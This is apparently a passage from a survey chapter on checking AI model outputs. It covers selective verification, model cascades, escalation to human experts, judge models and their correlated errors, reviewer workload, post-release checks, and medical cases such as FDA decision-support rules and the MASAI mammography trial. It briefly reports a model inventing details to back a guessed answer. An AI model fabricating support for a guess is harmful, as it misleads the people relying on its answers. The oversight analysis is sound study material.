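With 1% targets, the selective policy solved nearly as many puzzles as checking every move, with 46% fewer checks. Additional checks helped less as their number grew. Across a hundred puzzles, increasing the number of checks from 0 to 206 led to 8.5 more solved puzzles, or about 24 checks for each extra puzzle. Increasing it from 287 to 532 led to only 1.1 more, or about 223 checks for each extra puzzle. At $2 a check, an extra solved puzzle costs about $48 in the first case and $445 in the second.

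On the hardest MATH problems, the selective policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 full checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. The last checks were much more useful here, with about 23 needed for each extra correct answer. The quick scores were less decisive on these problems, so skipping a full check was riskier.

The costly checks in both experiments relied on an answer key. A hospital has no answer key for tomorrow's doses, so its costly check would be a pharmacist, who sometimes makes mistakes. If she misses an error during an audit, the thresholds treat the wrong answer as correct.

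### Choosing among several cheap checks

A cheap check that works on easy questions may be useless on hard ones. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, published in October, Hajihashemi and Shen extended the method to several cheap checks. For each answer, their system picks one check at random, favouring those that have so far been cheap and accurate. Each check has its own pair of thresholds.

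They tested it with two small models as the cheap checks, priced at 10% and 20% of the costly one. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and the system combined the chosen check's score with the share of the other four answers that agreed. The agreement mattered because the small models were poor judges, giving even wrong answers on MATH an average score of about 0.83.

With both targets at 20%, the combined system had the highest accuracy and the lowest total cost on all four sets of questions. On MATH it reached 73.3% accuracy at an average cost of 0.31 costly checks per answer. The better of the two small models, used alone with the original method, reached 69.8% at a cost of 0.34. The system also learned to choose the cheaper model less often on hard problems, 19% of the time instead of 55%.

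It isn't clear how much of the gain came from having two checks, because the two-check version also added the agreement signal and a way of refitting the scores. The single-check versions also did badly, accepting between 26% and 84% of wrong answers when the target was 20%. The original method allows for such misses in short runs, and these runs had only a few hundred problems each, so a designer shouldn't rely on the targets in the first weeks.

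Hajihashemi and Shen also changed the original method, in which an audit that finds a mistake stops the answer. Their system still accepts the answer and uses the audit only to adjust the thresholds. The audit can therefore happen after release without delaying anyone, which suits low-stakes answers. When a single mistake could kill someone, the designer should keep the original method.

### Cascades

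In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence score is low. This is meant to limit spending on the large model to hard questions. Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on the hardest MATH problems, with Qwen3 235B as the large model and each of three non-reasoning models as the small one. The small model estimated the probability that its own answer was true. Zellinger and Thomson used 250 questions to set the threshold for passing a question on and another 250 to test the result.

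If waiting costs nothing, sending every question straight to the large model usually did better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. A cascade can save time as well as money, so that threshold rises to $10 when waiting costs $0.50 a minute and to $1,000 when it costs $10 a minute. If a wrong diagnosis costs $333, the paper's estimate, the large model alone would be the better choice when waiting costs $0.50 a minute, and a cascade would be better at $10 a minute.

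The exception was Llama 3.1 405B. By itself it did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but as the first model in a cascade it beat the large model alone in most of the scenarios they tried, even with errors priced at up to $10,000. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to its unusually good self-check, and their formula for the error rate of a cascade shows why that matters:

cascade error = (1 − d)·s + d·b + Cov(escalate, large model wrong) − Cov(escalate, small model wrong)

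Here d is the share of questions escalated, s is the small model's error rate and b is the large model's. The first two terms give the error rate if the small model escalated at random. Each covariance measures how much more often the small model escalates questions that one of the models gets wrong than it would at random. The last term is the benefit of a good self-check.

Suppose the small model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and escalates 40 to the large model, which gets 3% wrong whichever questions it receives. If the small model chose the 40 at random, the cascade's error rate would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 3% = 19.2%. If the self-check is mediocre and the 40 include 20 of the small model's 30 mistakes, the covariance between escalation and error is 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08, and the error rate falls to 11.2%. If the self-check is good and the 40 include 28 of the mistakes, the covariance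 is 0.16 and the error rate is 3.2%, almost as low as the large model's 3%.

If the small model costs 0.36 cents per question and the large one 0.95 cents, as Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3 do in their data, the cascade saves 0.21 cents per question with either self-check. The cascade is worthwhile until an error costs about 2.6 cents with the mediocre self-check, or about $1.05 with the good one.

The result for errors that cost $10,000 is less reliable. One extra mistake in 250 questions adds $40 to the average cost of a question, so a question or two could have decided which system did better. Llama 3.1 405B also graded every model's answers, which may have made its self-check look better than it was. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was small, because the model had the correct answer when grading but not during the self-check.

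### Escalating to a person

In *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, Zellinger (2026) uses the length of a model's reasoning to decide which questions to pass to a human expert, because reasoning models tend to write more when they are struggling. On 500 of the hardest MATH problems, Qwen3 got 14 (2.8%) wrong. When the 7.5% of problems with the longest reasoning went to a person, the error rate on the rest fell below 1%. Those 38 or so problems contained at least 10 of the 14 mistakes, so an expert reviewing them would find an error in about one in four, compared with one in 36 across all 500.

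The same signal gave a smaller improvement for DeepSeek R1 and none for OpenAI's o3. Zellinger suspects that OpenAI's training weakened the link between length and difficulty. A designer should therefore test the signal on each new model before relying on it.

Waiting for the reasoning to finish is slow. Qwen3 took 126 seconds per question on average. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), an earlier version of the same work that Zellinger wrote with Thomson, puts a faster model in front of the reasoning model. The fast model answers if it is confident, sends the question directly to the person if it is very unsure, and otherwise passes it to the reasoning model.

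When Llama 3.1 405B took each question first and passed only 40% of them to the reasoning model Qwen3, the average wait fell by 38%, from 126 seconds to about 78. Llama takes about 12 seconds per question, so if Qwen3 had taken its usual 126 seconds on the questions it received, the average would have halved to 63 seconds. But Llama passes along harder questions, and Qwen3 spends longer on those, about 165 seconds each when calculated from the actual average. Zellinger calls this *latency drag*.

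Saving this time also lowered accuracy. Averaged over systems that send between 0% and 20% of questions to the person, Qwen3's accuracy on the remaining questions fell from 99% to 93%. The error rate therefore rose from about 1% to 7%, though Zellinger correctly describes the accuracy as still above 90%. At $1 a minute, the 48 seconds saved are worth about $0.79. The six extra errors per hundred answers outweigh that saving once an error costs more than about $13.

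These figures are for a person who answers instantly and never makes a mistake. If an expert received 7.5% of the questions and took 20 minutes on each, she would add an average of 90 seconds per question, nearly twice the time the fast model saved. Questions that are hard for a model may also be hard for her. Zellinger therefore recommends choosing experts by their error rate on the difficult questions, not on all of them.

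### When the errors fall on the costly cases

All of these methods count errors, but a hospital cares about how much harm those errors cause. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only on average over all the answers, so it doesn't indicate which wrong answers get through.

Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 90 wrong answers about visiting hours, which cost $5 each, and 10 wrong doses, which cost $5,000 each. The system meets its target by accepting 10 of the 100 wrong answers. The loss is $50 if all 10 are about visiting hours and $50,000 if all 10 are doses. The error rate is 10% in both cases, but the share of the possible loss that gets through is 0.1% in the first and 99% in the second. The second case can happen by chance, but it will happen every time if the model's answers about doses sound surer than its answers about visiting hours.

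The remedy is to set a different threshold for each level of stakes. Suppose the assistant answers 900 questions about appointments, where an error costs $20, and 100 about doses, where an error costs $2,000. An error-free check costs $2, so the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 90% for appointments and 99.9% for doses. In each group, 80% of the answers have a well-calibrated score of 98% and the rest have a score of 80%.

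| Rule | Cost for appointments | Cost for doses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 90% | $648 | $3,240 | $3,888 |
| One threshold of 99.9% | $1,800 | $200 | $2,000 |
| A separate threshold for each | $648 | $200 | $848 |

With the 90% threshold, 80 doses go out unchecked, each with a 98% chance of being right and an expected loss of $40. With the 99.9% threshold, every appointment gets checked, which wastes money. Setting separate thresholds for doses and appointments avoids both problems.

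The hospital could run Selective Strong Verification separately on doses, but the thresholds would adjust slowly. At these scores, 5.6 of every 100 doses are wrong. At 100 doses a day, 1,000 wrong ones would take about six months to accumulate, and even then the guarantee would be loose. When a kind of question is rare and dangerous, checking every answer is often simpler.

Separate thresholds also depend on the system recognising which questions are about doses. If it mistakes a dose for an appointment, it applies the 90% threshold, and the expected cost of that answer rises from $2 to $32.40. If it mistakes an appointment for a dose, unnecessary checks add only $1.28 on average. The system should therefore treat a question as a dose whenever the chance that it is one exceeds about 4%. If it mistook 38 or more of the 100 doses for appointments, the hospital would do better to check everything.

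Misjudging the cost of an error does less damage here than mislabelling the question. The hospital could put the cost of a wrong dose at $150 instead of $2,000 and still check all 100 doses, because the threshold would be 98.7% and no dose scores above 98%. But at an estimate of $90, the threshold would drop to 97.8%, and the system would release 80 of the doses unchecked. A hospital can tell a dose question from an appointment question by the form a nurse fills in, whereas the operator of a general chatbot often has no reliable way to know what the user will do with an answer.

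## What checks catch and how long they take

Choosing well which answers to check helps only if the check catches their mistakes. A calculator, a second language model and a pharmacist catch different mistakes, and their checks take from a fraction of a second to a day. The table below includes longer reasoning because designers often use it in place of a check, although it doesn't test the output separately.

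| Method | What it can catch | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning by the same model | Slips in the working | Seconds to minutes | It can't supply a fact the model lacks, and it can entrench a wrong guess |
| Repeated sampling | Mistakes the model makes only some of the time | Small if the runs happen at once, but each run costs money | The most common answer is wrong |
| Second model as judge | Many kinds of mistake, including faults in prose | Seconds to minutes | The judge makes the same mistake, or flags too many correct answers |
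| Tests and calculations | Whatever the test covers | Milliseconds upwards | Wrong inputs and untested parts pass |
| Source lookup | Invented or misquoted facts and references | Usually seconds | The source is incomplete or out of date |
| Formal proof | Any step that doesn't follow from the stated assumptions | Usually quick to check, often slow to write | The assumptions don't match the real problem |
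| Human review | Mistakes that take judgement or context to see | Minutes to days | The reviewer is rushed, overloaded or too trusting |

### Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Longer reasoning can increase the number of wrong answers as well as reduce it. Zhao and colleagues, who found little gain in accuracy on factual questions, also counted wrong answers separately from refusals. When GPT-5 mini used about 3,300 tokens of reasoning instead of 300, its share of wrong answers on one set of short questions rose by more than 15 percentage points. Most of the increases in the study came from models attempting questions they had declined when they reasoned less. Such questions accounted for 95% of the new wrong answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open model. In one transcript, it guessed a year, invented details to support the guess, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong answer.

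A few models, including Grok-3 mini, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. But about 93% of Grok-3 mini's improvement on the same questions came from refusing to answer. That would still help a nurse looking up a dose, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that longer reasoning could also make models less accurate on very easy questions. For example, they told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with a lot.

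When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason about questions with five distracting statements, its accuracy fell from 70% in shorter attempts to 30% in longer ones. Accuracy didn't fall when the researchers set the length, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. Accuracy also stayed high on standard arithmetic questions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A designer should test several reasoning lengths on their own questions before choosing the longest.

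Repeated sampling works only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one in 60% of runs. The majority answer from 5 runs is right about 68% of the time, and from 25 runs about 85%. If the model gives the right answer in only 40% of runs, taking the majority answer from 25 runs lowers the chance of being right to about 15%.

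The number of runs needed also rises quickly when the right answer and the most likely wrong one are almost equally likely. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that it grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two probabilities, so a gap half as wide requires about four times as many runs.

### A second model as judge

Checks that use language models can take much longer than the answer itself. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared several such checks, including self-criticism, voting, a judge model and a debate between models. A single check increased the waiting time by up to 28.9 times, so a two-second answer could take about a minute, and increased the cost by up to 53.2 times. Expensive checks weren't always more accurate than cheap ones, and some made the final answers worse, because extra rounds of checking can introduce conflicting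 judgements.

A more capable judge may not help. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers. On easy problems, better solvers were hardly better judges, and on the hardest problems, judging improved only once a model was capable enough. In some cases, replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, would have made little difference because neither helped much.

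Judges were also much better at catching the errors of weak models than those of strong ones. If a designer upgrades the model that writes the answers, the same check may therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes. In the earlier example of a 30-second check, the break-even loss was about $58 for a model with a 2% error rate. If the catch rate also fell from 80% to 60%, the break-even loss would rise to about $75.

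### Tests, proofs and lookups

Ordinary code can check some kinds of reasoning almost instantly. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built a program that checks a model's mathematics while the model is still writing. Whenever the model writes an equation that should always hold, the program puts numbers into both sides and compares the results. If they differ, it deletes everything after that equation, points out the mismatch and lets the model continue.

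Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time. On 2,700 problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the most accurate of three open models, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the third. Answers became only 6 to 7% longer. Even for the most accurate model, wrong answers fell by only about 15%. Many mistakes never appeared in an equation the program could test, and the models didn't always recover from those it found.

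In the dose calculation, such a check would miss a misread strength. The child needs 100 mg and the bottle holds 250 mg per millilitre. If the model writes "100 ÷ 250 = 4", a calculator will catch the mistake. But if the model misreads the strength as 25 mg per millilitre and writes "100 ÷ 25 = 4", the arithmetic is correct and the calculator won't catch the tenfold overdose.

Elimelech and colleagues' program tests equations at sample values, which is weaker than formal proof. In a formal proof, someone writes the claim and the argument in a precise logical language, and a program confirms that every step follows. A formal proof could show that dosing software correctly divides the required amount by the bottle's strength for every possible input, but not that a nurse had entered the right strength.

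A source lookup can catch a wrong input, since the drug's strength is on the label and in the drug reference, but a source may be incomplete. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured this weakness by testing programs that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. Working from memory, GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine ones. With up to five database searches per reference, it caught 96.7% but wrongly flagged 47.8%.

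The false alarms rose because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database leaves out some real papers. It would be better to treat an absence from one database as a reason to look further. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger did this with a program that passed uncertain cases to a language model. The best combination caught 99.0% of bad references with a false alarm rate of 3.7%. But they built the program alongside the test and regard this result as an upper limit.

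### Why most alarms can be false

When mistakes are rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of correct ones. Out of a thousand answers, it flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 15% of the answers it flags are wrong.

*HALLMARK* reports measured rates for this kind of problem. The table applies some of them to 1,000 references, 20 of which are bad. *HALLMARK* describes this 2% rate as realistic for a conference.

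| Checker | Bad references caught, of 20 | Genuine references flagged, of 980 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier only | 4.4 | 42 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.3 | 158 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19.3 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.2 | 688 | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share of real alarms, but it misses more than half of the bad references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches about nine more of them and produces about 118 more alarms, or roughly 13 for each extra catch. If a person takes $2 worth of time to check an alarm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the better choice whenever missing a bad reference costs more than about $27, even though a smaller share of its alarms are real.

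A second check on the flagged answers can remove many false alarms with little extra work. In the example with 1% of answers wrong, a second, independent check with the same rates would examine only about 59 answers. About 8 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, so about three quarters would be real. But the second check would also dismiss about one of the nine mistakes that the first check caught.

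In *HALLMARK*, changing only the wording of the instructions moved some models' false alarm rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. The rate can also change when the designer changes nothing. Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through the same online service, wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May and 15.4% in September. The age of the material matters too. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Anyone who uses a hosted model as a check should therefore keep a set of graded answers and test the model on it regularly.

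### How far repeated checks can go

Checks work better in combination if they miss different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, or one for every nine correct answers. A check that catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones will pass 20 wrong answers and 855 correct ones. That leaves one wrong answer for about every 43 correct ones.

Each check an answer passes multiplies its odds of being wrong by the share of wrong answers that pass, divided by the share of correct answers that pass:

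odds of error after t checks = odds before × ((1 − d) / (1 − f))^t

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* proves the same formula for checks whose mistakes are independent. Here the factor is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, so each check divides the odds by nearly five.

The number of checks needed grows slowly as the stakes rise. If a mistake does a thousand times as much damage, errors must be about a thousand times rarer to keep the expected loss the same. Four more checks cut the odds of an error by a factor of about 509, and five cut them by about 2,400, so five are enough. However, those five checks together would also flag 23% of correct answers.

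In practice, some mistakes get past every check. A misprint in a drug reference will mislead a model, a second model and a pharmacist if they all rely on it. The table assumes that each check still catches 80% of mistakes when used alone, but that 2 of the 100 wrong answers pass however many checks the designer runs.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers that pass if checks are independent | Wrong answers that pass if 2 escape every check | Correct answers that pass |
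|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 855 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 812 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 772 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 696 |

After three checks, the extra ones do little except flag correct answers. The remaining errors affect 0.2% of all answers, an average loss of $1 per answer if a mistake costs $500 and $1,000 per answer if it costs $500,000. Reducing this loss requires a check that catches mistakes the others all miss. A designer can look for such mistakes by collecting ones discovered in other ways, such as through complaints, and running all her checks on them.

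### Mistakes that models share

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

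Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement, though probably not all, may come from questions where the official answer is wrong, since good models would then agree on an answer that counts as a mistake.

A judge that answers the question itself and flags any different answer misses the mistakes it shares with the first model. Suppose the judge also gets wrong 40% of the questions the first model gets wrong. If they give the same answer a third of the time when both are wrong, the judge misses 13% of the first model's mistakes. If they do so 60% of the time, it misses 24%. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

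The agreement can be even stronger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, the judge in the example would miss 35% of mistakes. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but you couldn't tell which one from the vote.

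*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. This is weaker evidence of a shared fault, because some events surprise everyone. If two good forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they have the same error even though neither reasoned badly.

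Combining different kinds of checks is therefore safer than adding more models. For the dose, consulting a table of maximum doses and scanning the bottle's label would probably help more than giving the same question to a third or fourth model.

### How often to check a long task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything a person sees. Checking every step is slow, but if the work is checked only at the end, one early mistake can mean repeating the whole task.

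*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* works out the best compromise when a check catches every mistake and the agent returns to the last checked point after a failure. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step, k the number of steps between checks, and v the cost of a check, measured in steps. A stretch of k steps is free of mistakes with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average, and each attempt costs k + v. A task of n steps therefore costs:

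(n/k) × (k + v) / (1 − ε)^k

When mistakes are rare and checks don't take too much effort, the most efficient spacing between checks is about √(v/ε) steps, where v is the effort per check and ε is the error rate. If the error rate falls to a quarter, the agent can go about twice as long between checks.

The paper tested the rule on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, where the model made a mistake in 4.9% of steps. If a check takes as much work as one step, the formula gives a total of about 34 steps' work per chain for checking after every step, 24 for checking after every fourth, and 38 for checking only at the end. In a separate test of 100 chains, where a check took slightly less work than a step, checking every four steps left one failure and took 25.2 steps' work per chain, as predicted. In another set of chains with no checks, about half succeeded.

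That check used a program that combined the formulas for several steps in advance, and most real tasks offer no such shortcut. The rule also treats all steps alike, but when Ro and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into agents' work, mistakes in the last step did the most damage, followed by those in the first. Later steps often corrected mistakes in the middle steps.

### Human reviewers

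People miss mistakes too, and may miss more when they have to hurry. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants use rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Some saw an AI recommendation before deciding, and others only after making a first choice. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure relied too heavily on the AI when its recommendation came first. Those without time pressure didn't show this pattern.

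An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated timed and untimed periods. People changed their behaviour when the timer first appeared but mostly kept the new behaviour after it disappeared. If reviewers do the same at work, a rushed morning could affect the rest of the day.

In both experiments, people who relied too heavily on the AI in the first half also tended to do so in the second. A hospital could therefore measure each reviewer's catch rate by occasionally planting mistakes. It could also ask reviewers to work out the dose before they see the model's answer, though this takes longer. The participants weren't professionals and the patients weren't real, so the size of the effect could be quite different for pharmacists.

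Reviewers also have limited hours. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on each answer and works eight hours a day can review 48 answers a day. If 100 arrive every day, 260 are waiting after five days, and the last of them will wait more than five more working days. The delay from human review therefore depends on how many answers the system sends as well as how long each review takes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. By April 2026, engineers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while AI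 reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

People were still reviewing more code than before. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were later 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps the reviews that people stopped doing had caught little, the AI reviewers caught the same mistakes, or the harm hasn't appeared yet. As He and colleagues point out, reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and doesn't show whether code has become harder to maintain.

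Evidence is mixed on how often people review AI-written code in public software projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes that people wrote with AI ended without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a review rate of around 80% for other changes and typically about 8 percentage points less for AI-written ones. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. When people do review AI-written code, it can take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. The paper's own study, at the authors' company, found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

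Reviewing faster can catch more mistakes overall. Suppose 4% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes when she spends ten minutes on each answer but 60% when she spends five. In a day she finds about 1.7 mistakes at the slower pace and 2.3 at the faster one, because she reads twice as many answers. The faster pace is better if all mistakes are equally serious and the answers she doesn't reach would go out unread. If half of the answers are about drug doses and half are about films, she should spend ten minutes on each dose answer and leave the answers about films unchecked.

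Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the shortage of reviewers to grow. In their model, AI makes work steadily cheaper to produce, while scarce experts and slow feedback make it more expensive to verify. They argue that competition will push companies to release unchecked work instead of waiting. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini adds that AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to spot mistakes. The growing shortage is a forecast from a model, but He and colleagues' company did reduce the share of work that people examined when it was short of reviewers.

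### Checking after release

If a mistake can be undone, the check can run after the answer goes out. This removes the delay for correct answers, but a wrong answer may do some harm before the check catches it.

Suppose the same check could run before or after release and would catch the same mistakes either way. Running it first costs w in delay on every answer. Running it afterwards costs u for each mistake it catches, where u covers the harm done in the meantime, the work of undoing the mistake and any loss that can't be undone. With an error probability of p and a catch rate of d, checking afterwards is cheaper when:

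p·d·u < w

With the earlier figures of 4%, 80% and $0.50 for a 30-second delay, checking afterwards is better only if u is below about $15.63. A clinic that can correct a wrong appointment letter with a $1 text message should send the letter and check it afterwards. For a $500 payment that the bank can't recover, p·d·u is $16, which is more than the $0.50 cost of the delay, so the check should come first.

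A slower check can reverse the decision. Suppose the bank recovers nine payments out of ten and charges $10 for each attempt. The average cost of undoing a mistake is then $10 + 0.1 × $500 = $60, and p·d·u is $1.92. Waiting costs $1 a minute, so this is more than the $0.50 cost of waiting 30 seconds but much less than the $15 cost of waiting 15 minutes. The company should wait for the 30-second check but run the 15-minute one after sending the payment, as long as the bank's chance of recovering it doesn't fall much in those 15 minutes.

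Ro and colleagues used the same idea inside an agent's work. Their system starts the next step while still checking the last one. If the check changes the result substantially, the system discards the later work and restarts from the corrected result. This took up to 48.7% less time than waiting for each check. The method suits tasks where checks seldom change anything. For instructions, code and mathematics, most checks left at least 60 to 80% of outputs unchanged, but some checks on tasks that used outside tools left only 10 to 13% unchanged, so the system would usually have to redo the work.

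Discarding unfinished work is harmless only if nothing has left the system. An agent can delete a draft email, but it can't take back one that a customer has already read. The deadline for a check is therefore the last moment when somebody can still prevent the harm, and that moment may be well after the answer appears. If a nurse takes two minutes to draw up an injection, the software can show the dose immediately and use those two minutes to check it. This works only if the software is certain to reach her when the check fails, and if she doesn't give the injection until the check has finished.

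## Medicine

A doctor can harm a patient by acting on a wrong answer or by waiting too long for the right one. When a clot causes a stroke, brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment. But a patient with a week of blood-pressure tablets left loses nothing if a doctor reads the renewal request tomorrow.

A hospital could reasonably use the same model for a prescription renewal and a stroke but check its answers differently. Suppose 4% of the model's answers are wrong and a wrong answer costs $5,000 on average. A doctor's review takes 15 minutes, costs $20 and catches 90% of the mistakes. Ignoring false alarms, the review prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.9 × $5,000 = $180, for a net gain of $160 before any cost of delay. It is worthwhile as long as delay costs less than about $10.70 a minute. A doctor should review the renewal, because waiting costs nothing until the tablets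 run out. If each minute's delay in treating a stroke costs $100, the review would add $1,500 in delay costs, so the hospital should act on the model's answer immediately.

A hospital can let a model's stroke alert summon the stroke team unchecked, because the team can stand down if the alert is wrong. It can then use a brain scan to rule out bleeding before anyone gives a clot-dissolving drug, which can kill a patient whose stroke comes from bleeding. The scan is worth the wait because its result decides the treatment. Staff still have to look for strokes themselves, since no alert goes out when the model misses one.

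A renewal can also become urgent if the patient has run out of tablets. The fallback action could then be to supply a few days of the same drug while a doctor reviews the request.

### When a doctor has no time to review

In the United States, the time a doctor has to review a recommendation affects the legal status of the software that makes it. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's rules for devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion.

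Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from device regulation. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

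The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion because the professional probably won't have time for an independent review. It adds that people rely too much on automated advice when they have to act urgently. Swaroop and colleagues' experiments with hurried participants support this, at least when the AI's recommendation came first.

Software that searches a patient's records for signs of stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The FDA also gives pairs of examples that differ mainly in urgency. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software would be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA makes the same distinction between software that gives advice on chronic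 low back pain and software that gives advice on back pain after an injury, which would be a regulated device.

Software regulated as a medical device can still be sold, but the manufacturer must meet requirements that can include getting FDA clearance or approval first. When the doctor can't check each answer, the checking has to happen earlier, as it does for emergency braking.

The boundary is vague, however. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved its discussion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, but still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next week has to guess whether its product qualifies. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it only covers whether a doctor could review the advice.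 A doctor with four minutes per patient may accept a non-urgent recommendation as uncritically as an urgent one.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Breast screening is less urgent, so there is time for a person to read every scan. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether an AI system could decide which scans needed both radiologists.

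The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read scans that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains, but no woman received a result from the AI alone.

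The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Later analyses also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The figures below for cancers found and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, those for interval cancers from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double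 Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and those in the last two rows from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
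| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut lowers the average from 2 readings per woman to about 1.12, so only about one woman in eight could have had her scan read by two readers.

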